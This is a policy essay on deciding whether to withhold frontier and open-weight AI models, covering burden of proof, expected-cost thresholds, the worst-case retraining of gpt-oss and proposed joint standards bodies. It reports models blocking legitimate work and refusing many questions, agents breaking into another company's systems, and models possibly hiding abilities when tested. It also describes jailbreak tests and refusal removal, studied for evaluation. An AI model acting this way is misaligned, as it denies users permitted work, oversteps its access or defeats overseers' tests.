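Outside evaluators can test a model without the developer's involvement once its weights are published. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models, as having had "no company involvement". By contrast, METR evaluated models such as GPT-5 in partnership with OpenAI.

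CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the same way, downloading the weights of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 and running them on its own systems. DeepSeek could not refuse CAISI access or stop it from publishing the evaluation, which came out on 30 September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

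The test results also came too late to affect the release. R1 had been available for eight months and V3.1 for about six weeks, so anyone could have kept a copy. Testing faster would not have helped much, since people can copy the weights within minutes of publication.

A government can still restrict who uses such a model. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House in October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That might protect the agencies, but an attacker elsewhere could keep using a copy they had already downloaded.

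## How much doubt is enough to hold a model back?

Nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model after its release, so the signatories of a release agreement need to decide in advance what happens to a model that might be over the threshold. They have to agree on who bears the burden of proof, and so loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be.

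Suppose evaluators finish their tests and estimate a 30% chance that a model is over the withholding threshold. Even if everyone accepts that estimate, whether the developer may release the model depends on who has the burden of proof. If the rule is "hold only if danger is shown", the developer may go ahead, because those who want to stop the release haven't made their case, but if the rule is "release only if danger is ruled out", the developer must wait because it hasn't ruled danger out.

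The standard then determines how strict each rule is. "Ruled out" could mean a chance below 10% or below 0.1%, and a model with a 5% chance of being over the threshold would pass only the first. These choices matter most for models near a threshold, where even a hundred test runs may not show whether the model is over it.

### Acting on a danger that nobody could rule out

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden of proof on the company. It required stricter protections for a model that had reached a Capability Threshold, and also for one that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

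Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get those protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly beat its predecessor on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but it released the model with the protections in place and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

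The precaution made the model more expensive to run and sometimes less useful. Anthropic added classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs. It described the extra computing they needed as "moderate" and expected them to block some legitimate requests. It also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's parameters from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

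In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs software for its users, as High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In testing, the agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But it did worse than the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols, and experts who tried it found errors that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

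OpenAI chose caution because its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and small improvements add up. It released the agent but trained it to withhold detailed help on biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, a category that includes some vaccine research. A monitoring system also checked the agent's answers. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 84% of the answers it should have stopped, but 35% of the answers it flagged were acceptable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological as well as nuclear threats, praised the classification in *Risky Business*. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5.

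Astra's case was more disruptive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described some of the effects of the company's response. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Doubt about Astra was only part of the reason, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

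By 1 September OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, the model also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, using flaws it had discovered itself. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

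OpenAI still planned to release Astra soon, and AFP reported that the rollout began two days later. The company planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned its safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

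Neither company withheld any of these three models. They have used "cannot rule out" as a standard for adding safeguards and, with Astra, for pausing some internal work, but not yet for withholding a model.

### How likely does a crossing have to be?

Signatories can derive a standard of proof from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is over the threshold, $H$ the cost of releasing a model that is over it, and $D$ the cost of holding one that is not. Releasing has an expected cost of $pH$, and holding has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$. Holding is better when $pH > (1-p)D$, which rearranges to

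$$p > \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

If a wrongful release does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful hold, then $H = 50D$ and the signatories should hold any model with more than about a 2% chance of being over the threshold. A rule that required 95% certainty of danger would make sense only if a wrongful hold did 19 times as much harm as a wrongful release. That assumption is hard to defend for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

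A developer can withdraw a hosted model. If it can do so in time to avert 90% of the harm, $H$ falls from $50D$ to $5D$ and the figure rises to about 17%. If the chance of a crossing is 10%, a hold has an expected loss of $0.9D$, compared with $5D$ for an open-weight release and $0.5D$ for a hosted one. The developer should therefore keep the weights private but go ahead with a hosted release.

| Cost of a wrongful release if nobody can reverse it | Hold an open-weight model above | Hold a hosted model above, if withdrawal averts 90% of the harm |
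|---|---|---|
| $5D$ | 17% | 67% |
| $50D$ | 2% | 17% |
| $500D$ | 0.2% | 2% |
| $5{,}000D$ | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The assumption that withdrawal averts 90% of the harm is more plausible for some dangers than for others. OpenAI's analysis of biological attacks for ChatGPT agent suggested that an attacker would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months, so a developer that noticed within days could prevent most of the harm. But an attacker who has used a model to find a browser flaw still knows the flaw after losing access. If withdrawal averted only half the harm, the threshold for a hosted model would be about 4%, close to the 2% for open weights. It would fall to 2% if someone stole the parameters, which is one reason the security controls around Opus 4 mattered.

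Open weights may deserve an even stricter standard than the table suggests. A developer that holds back the weights can still offer the model through its own servers, so the public loses only the benefits of open access. The developer can also publish the weights later if the doubts prove unfounded, but it cannot recall them once they are published.

A short hold for further testing needs less justification than a long one. Suppose $H$ is again $50D$, the loss from a two-week hold is $D/20$, and the extra tests have an even chance of detecting a crossing. The hold is worthwhile if $p \times 0.5 \times 50D$ exceeds $D/20$, which happens when $p$ is above 0.2%. The preliminary results therefore easily justified pausing Astra to investigate, even though they might not have justified withholding it for a year.

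Once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, $p$ was close to one, and the rule, taken literally, would have required OpenAI to withhold it. If the threshold applies to a model *with* its safeguards, $p$ is instead the probability that the model is still too dangerous with them in place. The evidence about Astra's safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch what Astra let through.

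#### When nobody agrees on the harm

People disagree widely about $H$. The Frontier Model Forum says AI risk is hard to estimate partly because new kinds of failure are possible and society might respond in complicated ways. It also expects any explicit limit on risk to involve difficult trade-offs between values.

The signatories don't have to settle all of this, because the rule depends only on the ratio of $H$ to $D$. A signatory who thinks the ratio is 20 should hold models above 4.8%, and one who thinks it is 100 should hold models above 1%. They will disagree about a model at 3% but agree to hold one at 10% and release one at 0.5%.

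Developers will find it harder to agree on a ratio if each counts only its own losses. A developer bears most of $D$ itself, through lost sales, while strangers would bear most of $H$. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that food and drug regulators don't let manufacturers be the only judges of safety, for much the same reason. It also recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty.

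The rule gives no useful answer if someone treats $H$ as unbounded, for example because any sufficiently capable model might end humanity. The permitted probability then falls to zero, and no model could pass. Withholding a model might also carry a tiny chance of an enormous loss, such as missing the defence against a future pandemic. If both losses are treated as infinite, the rule can't compare them.

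Very large finite values cause a similar problem, because tests share assumptions. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of being over the threshold, and there is a 5% chance that every available test would miss a crossing for the same reason. Even if the model passes all of them, the chance that it is over the threshold is still at least

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8} \approx 1.2\%.$$

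That could be low enough for an open-weight release if $H$ is $50D$, but never if $H$ is $500D$. Further tests would help only if they did not share the flaw.

The probabilities are also judgments. When OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical, it might have meant a 5% chance or a 50% chance. A joint body using this rule would have to ask evaluators for a number, or at least a range, and record how accurate their past estimates were.

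### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The company knew that attackers could retrain them, so its researchers did so first, making the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did this.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they made one version for biology, trained on specialist questions and on using a web browser, and another for hacking, trained on 264 challenges that involve breaking into a system or cracking a code.

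The training improved the model's biology results considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open-weight model, with browsing.

The hacking version barely improved. Neither it nor any other model tested could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking version would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts might be feasible for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

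METR (2025) reviewed the methods and results and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI set the scope of the review, asking for recommendations about catastrophic risk that would improve elicitation or add tests, and that its researchers could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. This scrutiny was useful, but the time limit left little room for a reviewer who thought the study needed another three months. OpenAI published lists of the recommendations it had adopted and those it had not.

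OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after the retraining. OpenAI also thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

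The evidence is stronger for hacking, where the model was far from the threshold. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used o3 as a reference point because OpenAI had judged it below High. But the month before, the company had described its previous models as on the cusp of that level, so a model about as capable as o3 was probably not far below the threshold. The researchers also acknowledged that better data, more elaborate harnesses or further training on scientific knowledge might have drawn out more ability.

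OpenAI added precautions to a hosted product slightly more capable than o3, then published the weights of gpt-oss, which was about as capable as o3. Under the decision rule, it should have demanded more certainty before publishing the weights. It did so in one respect, by simulating a well-funded attacker instead of testing the model as released. But if there was more than a small chance that a better-equipped attacker could push gpt-oss over the threshold, the case for releasing it depended heavily on how little it added to existing models.

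### If the danger is already public

The marginal-risk argument is that signatories should count only the harm a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose a wrongful open-weight release would do $50D$ of harm if nothing comparable existed, but attackers could do 95% of that harm with models they already have. The release then adds only $2.5D$ of harm, and the signatories should hold the model only if the chance of a crossing exceeds about 29%, instead of 2%.

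This argument is good when the comparison is sound, because withholding a copy of something that anyone can download protects nobody. Wallace and colleagues gave added harm more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases because the company would have few ways to intervene after publishing gpt-oss.

The argument often fails in its choice of comparison. A hosted model like o3 shows what people can do today, but its developer can still monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw it. For an open-weight release, it is therefore more informative to compare the model with other open-weight models. Even then, test scores don't capture everything. Wallace and colleagues mention that models might also differ in how easily an attacker can retrain or run them, and in how often they invent facts. A model with the same score as its predecessor could still let many more people carry out an attack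 if it ran on a cheap computer.

A comparison can also overstate the danger a new model adds. OpenAI retrained its own model for the study but not the existing open-weight ones, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those already were and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. A developer in a dispute should have to treat both models the same way. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other public models, in its dispute with the US government, raised the same kind of question for a hosted release.

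A more basic objection is that small steps add up. Suppose the best public model scores 40 on a danger scale and signatories regard 70 as intolerable, but they permit any release that scores no more than five points above the best public model. If every new model adds four points, the eighth reaches 72 without anyone breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Developers who take turns can get there quickly, and one careless release lets all the others go further.

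OpenAI gave this reason for its caution with ChatGPT agent, and Wallace and colleagues raised the same concern in their study. They recommend considering absolute risk along with marginal risk so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level. Signatories could do this by fixing the baseline at a past date, as OpenAI did when it chose the tools of 2021, or by setting an absolute limit that applies whatever others have released. An absolute limit has a real drawback, since it will sometimes stop a model that adds very little risk, but without one developers can use the marginal-risk argument to justify every step towards the threshold and beyond it.

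### The case against precaution

Safeguards and holds also do harm. ChatGPT agent refuses some people who are working on vaccines, and Astra's safeguards might interrupt some who are trying to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations, and argued that open models could be especially useful in global health, where cost and privacy often limit what people can use. A signatory that leaves such benefits out of $D$ will set the permitted probability too low.

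These losses are harder to see than an attack. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital, investigators may trace the attack back to the model, but nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed model would have helped. Officials and developers who expect blame only for visible harm may therefore withhold too many models. The decision rule reduces this risk somewhat if signatories estimate $D$ openly, with input from doctors and network defenders as well as the company that wants to sell the model.

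Strict standards can also entrench the largest companies. A developer with billions in revenue can afford security controls like those around Opus 4, a 20% monitoring overhead and millions for retraining, but a small competitor may not. If the largest companies write the agreement, they have a commercial reason to choose tests that only they can afford. The problem is limited for now because few small developers have models near the thresholds, but Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. Signatories could reduce the problem by paying for the required tests from a common fund.

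The most serious objection is that some standards would stop every model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list the assumptions behind their safety tests and defend them before outside experts. Developers would have to show, for example, that they had considered all relevant threats, that a model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the real ones, and that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. Development of high-risk systems would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger, or if the experts did not judge the assumptions to hold "with very high probability".

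Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concede that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They are more optimistic about assumptions concerning misuse by people, because evaluators can learn what a human attacker would need. A system acting on its own might find a route to harm that no human had considered, or deliberately do badly in tests. If applied strictly today, their rule would halt development of any system for which the danger of it acting on its own matters. They might well accept this result, but it would turn a procedure for deciding about individual models into a general ban, and companies that wanted to release anything would have little reason to sign.

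Signatories can put the burden of proof on the developer without demanding certainty. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe enough to sell, but regulators tell them which kinds of trial they expect and accept that rare side effects may appear later. For an open-weight model, an agreement could require the developer to retrain it as a well-funded attacker would, compare it with existing models under equal conditions, and give outside reviewers enough time to request further tests. The developer could publish the weights only if it had completed these steps and the evaluators put the chance that the model crosses the threshold below an agreed figure, such as 2%.

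## Could a joint body decide for all the developers?

If a developer may publish a model's weights only when the chance of a crossing is below 2%, someone has to estimate that chance. The developer would want a low estimate, and its rivals might want a high one. A joint body could make one estimate that binds them all. Researchers and developers have proposed several such bodies, but none appears to have begun ruling on releases by December 2026.

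### One model fails and everyone pauses

Alaga and Schuett (2023) set out an early scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
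5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The third step requires much more than withholding one model. A dangerous capability that appears in one developer's model will probably appear in its rivals' models soon, and a developer that stops alone loses its lead. If everyone stops, the developer that reports a bad result still loses sales but doesn't fall behind its rivals, so it has less reason to run weak tests. But one mistaken result can halt several companies.

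Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to pause. Pausing could be entirely voluntary, with only public pressure behind it. Developers could sign an agreement to pause under set conditions. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Or the law could require them to run tests and pause if a model fails.

A shared auditor would do the most to prevent disputes. It would test every signatory's models in the same way, so two developers could not get opposite verdicts because one used a better harness. Developers would show their models to the auditor rather than to competitors, who would need to know only that a model had failed and which work to stop. But the auditor's mistakes would affect every signatory, and its authority would come from contracts that a developer might decline to renew. Alaga and Schuett considered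 coordinated pausing promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

### What the developers have planned

In July 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body's rules could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokers.

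Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, it would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Industry would provide most of the money. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that most board members would be independent, serving alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

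During the voluntary stage, the body could not block a release. Hassabis expected that once its tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. That would amount to a power to block, although only the government could enforce it against a developer that refused. Hassabis left open who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

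The plan also barely covers decisions on individual models. A board of eminent scientists can oversee an organisation without ruling on each model, in which case someone else would have to decide whether a model with mixed results had passed. The online commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes the proposal as an improvement but notes that it gives few details.

Other company heads wanted different bodies to hold the power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with those of Amodei, who wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who favoured an international forum led by the United States.

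At first the government seemed likely to create the body itself. Kahn relates that Bloomberg reported the Trump administration was considering an AI self-regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. The effort later stalled. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

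They provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The fullest account of its intended work is a Chinese-language article by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI.

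None of these tasks includes deciding that a developer must withhold a model. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. SAFA does not seem to have launched by the start of December. From what is publicly known, it could standardise tests to make threshold determinations easier to compare, but it could not overrule a signatory.

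### What makes FINRA more than a club

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that makes and enforces rules for Wall Street and licenses securities professionals. FINRA's power depends on federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. Three AI companies could set up a similar organization within a few months, but it would lack that power without a similar law.

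FINRA's sanctions have force because membership is compulsory. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally can't operate as a broker. If a voluntary AI body expelled a developer, the developer could keep selling its models and would no longer have to follow the body's rules. The SEC also supervises FINRA, approving most of its rule changes and reviewing its disciplinary decisions, so brokers can't loosen the rules on their own.

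| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary, then in effect a condition of selling frontier models in the US | Terms undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Unknown |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the brokerage business | None at first, then exclusion from the US market | None specified |

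Even with these powers, FINRA may be too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find occasional multimillion-dollar fines cheaper than complying.

FINRA's newer power to label a high-risk brokerage "restricted", as a warning to investors, is closer to a threshold determination. FINRA labeled no firms in the first year it had this power, while SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises litigators who sue brokers, so its count may be too high. Even so, a self-regulator may be reluctant to use its powers against the members who fund it.

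A voluntary body could replace some of FINRA's legal force with contracts. Each signatory could deposit money that it would forfeit if it released a model during a hold. Releases are public, so a breach would be obvious. If withholding the model would cost $500 million, as in the earlier illustration, a deposit somewhat larger than that would make defying the body unprofitable. But US courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment that works as a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, so signatories would have to draft the clause carefully. Smaller developers might also be unable to afford the deposit.

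### Who should sit on the panel?

If the signatories gave a panel the power to order a hold, the obvious members would be other developers, who know how to test frontier models and have the computing power to do it.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each ran its own safety tests through the other's developer interface, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. OpenAI found that in some tests of whether models invent facts, Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made the models less useful. It is encouraging that each company let a competitor publish unflattering results about its models. But the models were already public, so no release depended on the results, and most of the tests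 concerned how the models behaved, not whether they could help someone build a weapon.

In September 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, proposed that rivals test one another's models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to take part, along with "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercially available models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Those tests would come too late to prevent a release, though they could reveal a reason to withdraw a hosted model.

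Rivals that test each other's models have motives to be too harsh and too lenient. A competitor gains customers if a model stays off the market, so it may exaggerate a borderline result. Two developers that test each other repeatedly may also go easy on one another for fear of a harsh verdict in return. Random assignment would weaken both motives because no developer would know who would judge its next model. With only four or five developers, though, the same pairs would soon be testing each other again.

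Protecting developers' secrets is harder. To find the worst a model can do, a tester needs a version without refusals, details of the safeguards and enough time before launch. A rival with this access would learn when the product was coming and perhaps how it was trained, and could use the model's answers to train its own. The proposed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would address part of this problem by barring each side from keeping the other's data and allowing access only through the developer interface. However, restricting access to that interface makes it harder to draw out a model's full ability.

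Independent experts raise fewer commercial worries, but few people understand frontier models and have no ties to their makers. The reported list of possible scientific advisers to SAFA included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. 李 reported that some people on the list had not yet been approached. Barnes and Christiano are both well qualified, but METR is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors and might need accreditation from SAFA, while Christiano has ties to a developer and a government institute that might disagree with each other about a model. A panel could manage such ties by publishing them and excluding members from cases where they have a conflict, if enough other members remained to hear the case.

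Experts also need authority. GAAIA, a congressional bill, would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit frontier developers and judge whether their precautions were adequate. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* found that the bill did not force companies to follow an auditor's recommendations. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that companies must be required to fix the deficiencies that testers find, with a "clear allocation of responsibilities". She warned that evaluation could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

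Government institutes can use classified knowledge about weapons and have no product to sell, but political pressure can affect their work. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine the most complex models. An institute without legal powers also depends on the developer's consent. Fladgate noted that Anthropic chose not to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release, a first for a major model.

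A mixed panel could give each group the work it does best. Rival developers would have no vote but could submit evidence, since a jailbreak found by a competitor is useful whatever the competitor's motive, provided someone neutral can reproduce it. Government scientists would test for weapons-related abilities in secure facilities, and independent experts would hold most of the votes. The developer would keep the model's parameters on its own servers, and testers would come to it. Keeping them there matters more with a joint body than with a single auditor, because an organisation that held copies of every frontier model would be a very attractive target for thieves.

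### How many votes should it take?

Suppose three evaluators test a model. Each detects a real crossing 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on a safe model 10% of the time, independently of the others. If $x$ is the chance that one evaluator votes to hold, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ do so is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}x^j(1-x)^{n-j}.$$

Here $x$ is 0.8 for a model over the threshold and 0.1 for one below it.

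As in the previous section, let $D$ be the loss from withholding a safe model and $H$ the loss from releasing one over the threshold. For the table, we assume that 20% of the models that reach the panel are over the threshold, and that $H = 50D$ for an open-weight release and $5D$ for a hosted one.

| Votes needed to hold | Real crossings held | Safe models held | Expected loss, open-weight | Expected loss, hosted |
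|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99% | 27% | $0.30D$ | $0.22D$ |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% | $1.06D$ | $0.13D$ |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | $4.88D$ | $0.49D$ |

Requiring a unanimous vote to hold a model works badly for both open-weight and hosted releases, because it lets through nearly half of the models that should be held. One vote should be enough to hold an open-weight release, while a majority works better for a hosted one. With these numbers, the best rule switches from a majority to a single vote when a wrongful release is about ten times as bad as a wrongful hold.

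For example, if only one evaluator votes to hold, there is about a 9% chance that the model is over the threshold. In the earlier example, signatories should hold an open-weight model if that chance is above 2% and a hosted model if it is above 17%, so the same vote should stop the developer from publishing the weights but let it offer the model through its servers. In either case, a single vote could also trigger a short hold for more tests, with a majority needed to extend it.

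False alarms do more harm when developers pause together. If five developers each submitted one safe model, and a single vote to withhold any of them made everyone pause, at least one false alarm would occur 79% of the time. Under majority rule, the figure would be 13%. Developers would soon abandon a scheme that usually stopped them without good reason, so a rule that makes sense for one open-weight model could wreck an agreement to pause together.

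Voting also gives each evaluator's judgement the same weight, even when some have much better evidence. Suppose one evaluator has months of full access, detects 95% of models over the threshold and wrongly flags 5% of those below it. Two others have only a few days, detect half of the models over the threshold and wrongly flag 10% of those below it. If the first evaluator votes to hold and the other two vote to release, the majority favours release. Yet the chance that the model is over the threshold is about 59%, starting from the same 20%. A panel that collected probabilities, along with a record of each evaluator's access and past accuracy, would avoid this mistake.

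The effect of a biased member also depends on the voting rule. When one vote is enough to order a hold, a rival's representative who always votes to hold can block every release. Under majority rule, that person would raise the false alarm rate from 3% to 19%. A representative who always votes to release would cut detection from 90% to 64%, because both other members would have to notice the danger. Larger panels help. If any two of five honest and independent evaluators can order a hold, the panel catches 99% of crossings with a false alarm rate of 8%. But few specialised evaluators exist, so finding five skilled teams for every release would be difficult at present.

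### When everyone misses the same thing

These figures assume that the evaluators make their mistakes independently, but they may share benchmarks, harnesses and ideas about how an attack would work. If all three ran the same test and always got the same result, they would catch 80% of crossings and hold 10% of safe models under every voting rule, just as one evaluator would.

Even a partial overlap in what the evaluators miss makes their joint verdict much less reliable. Suppose one threshold crossing in ten involves a danger that none of the evaluators tests for, while each still detects 80% overall because it does better on the rest. If one vote is enough to withhold the model, joint detection drops from 99% to 90%. If all three clear the model, the chance that it is over the threshold is 3.4%, compared with 0.3% when their errors are independent. A unanimous verdict of "safe" would therefore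 not meet a 2% limit for open weights.

Evaluators can share false alarms too. If a flaw in a common test makes all three wrongly flag the same 5% of safe models, and each evaluator's overall false alarm rate stays at 10%, unanimous false alarms rise from 0.1% to 5%. A developer facing three votes against it could reasonably ask whether all three came from the same faulty test.

A shared auditor that used one method for every developer would make verdicts consistent, but the method's weaknesses would affect all of them. The signatories could instead standardise the model version, the wording of the threshold and the minimum effort, while letting each evaluator choose its own tests and harness. Evaluators should also record their conclusions before they see anyone else's. Even this would not help if a model could detect that it was being tested and hid its abilities, since it might deceive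 every evaluator in the same way.

### Would the agreement be legal?

In a release agreement, competitors agree that one of them will keep a product off the market. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive doesn't automatically excuse one. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

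Companies can also use joint standards to shut out rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390, and the court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability. An AI body whose founders could outvote newcomers would invite the same suspicion.

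Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay on slowing AI development. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action in California. They claimed that the public endorsements of Amodei's plan formed an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

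Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the plaintiffs' argument matters for any joint body. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reported that they accept a company's right to slow down by itself for safety but object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". On that basis, they would accept OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but might object to a hold that Anthropic and Google had voted to impose on OpenAI.

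Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was unsympathetic to a waiver. Fladgate reported that he said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". His objection is reasonable, because SAFA's three founders are among the companies with the most to lose from new competitors, and they would help define which models need testing. They could design a system that suits them even if they sincerely want safer AI.

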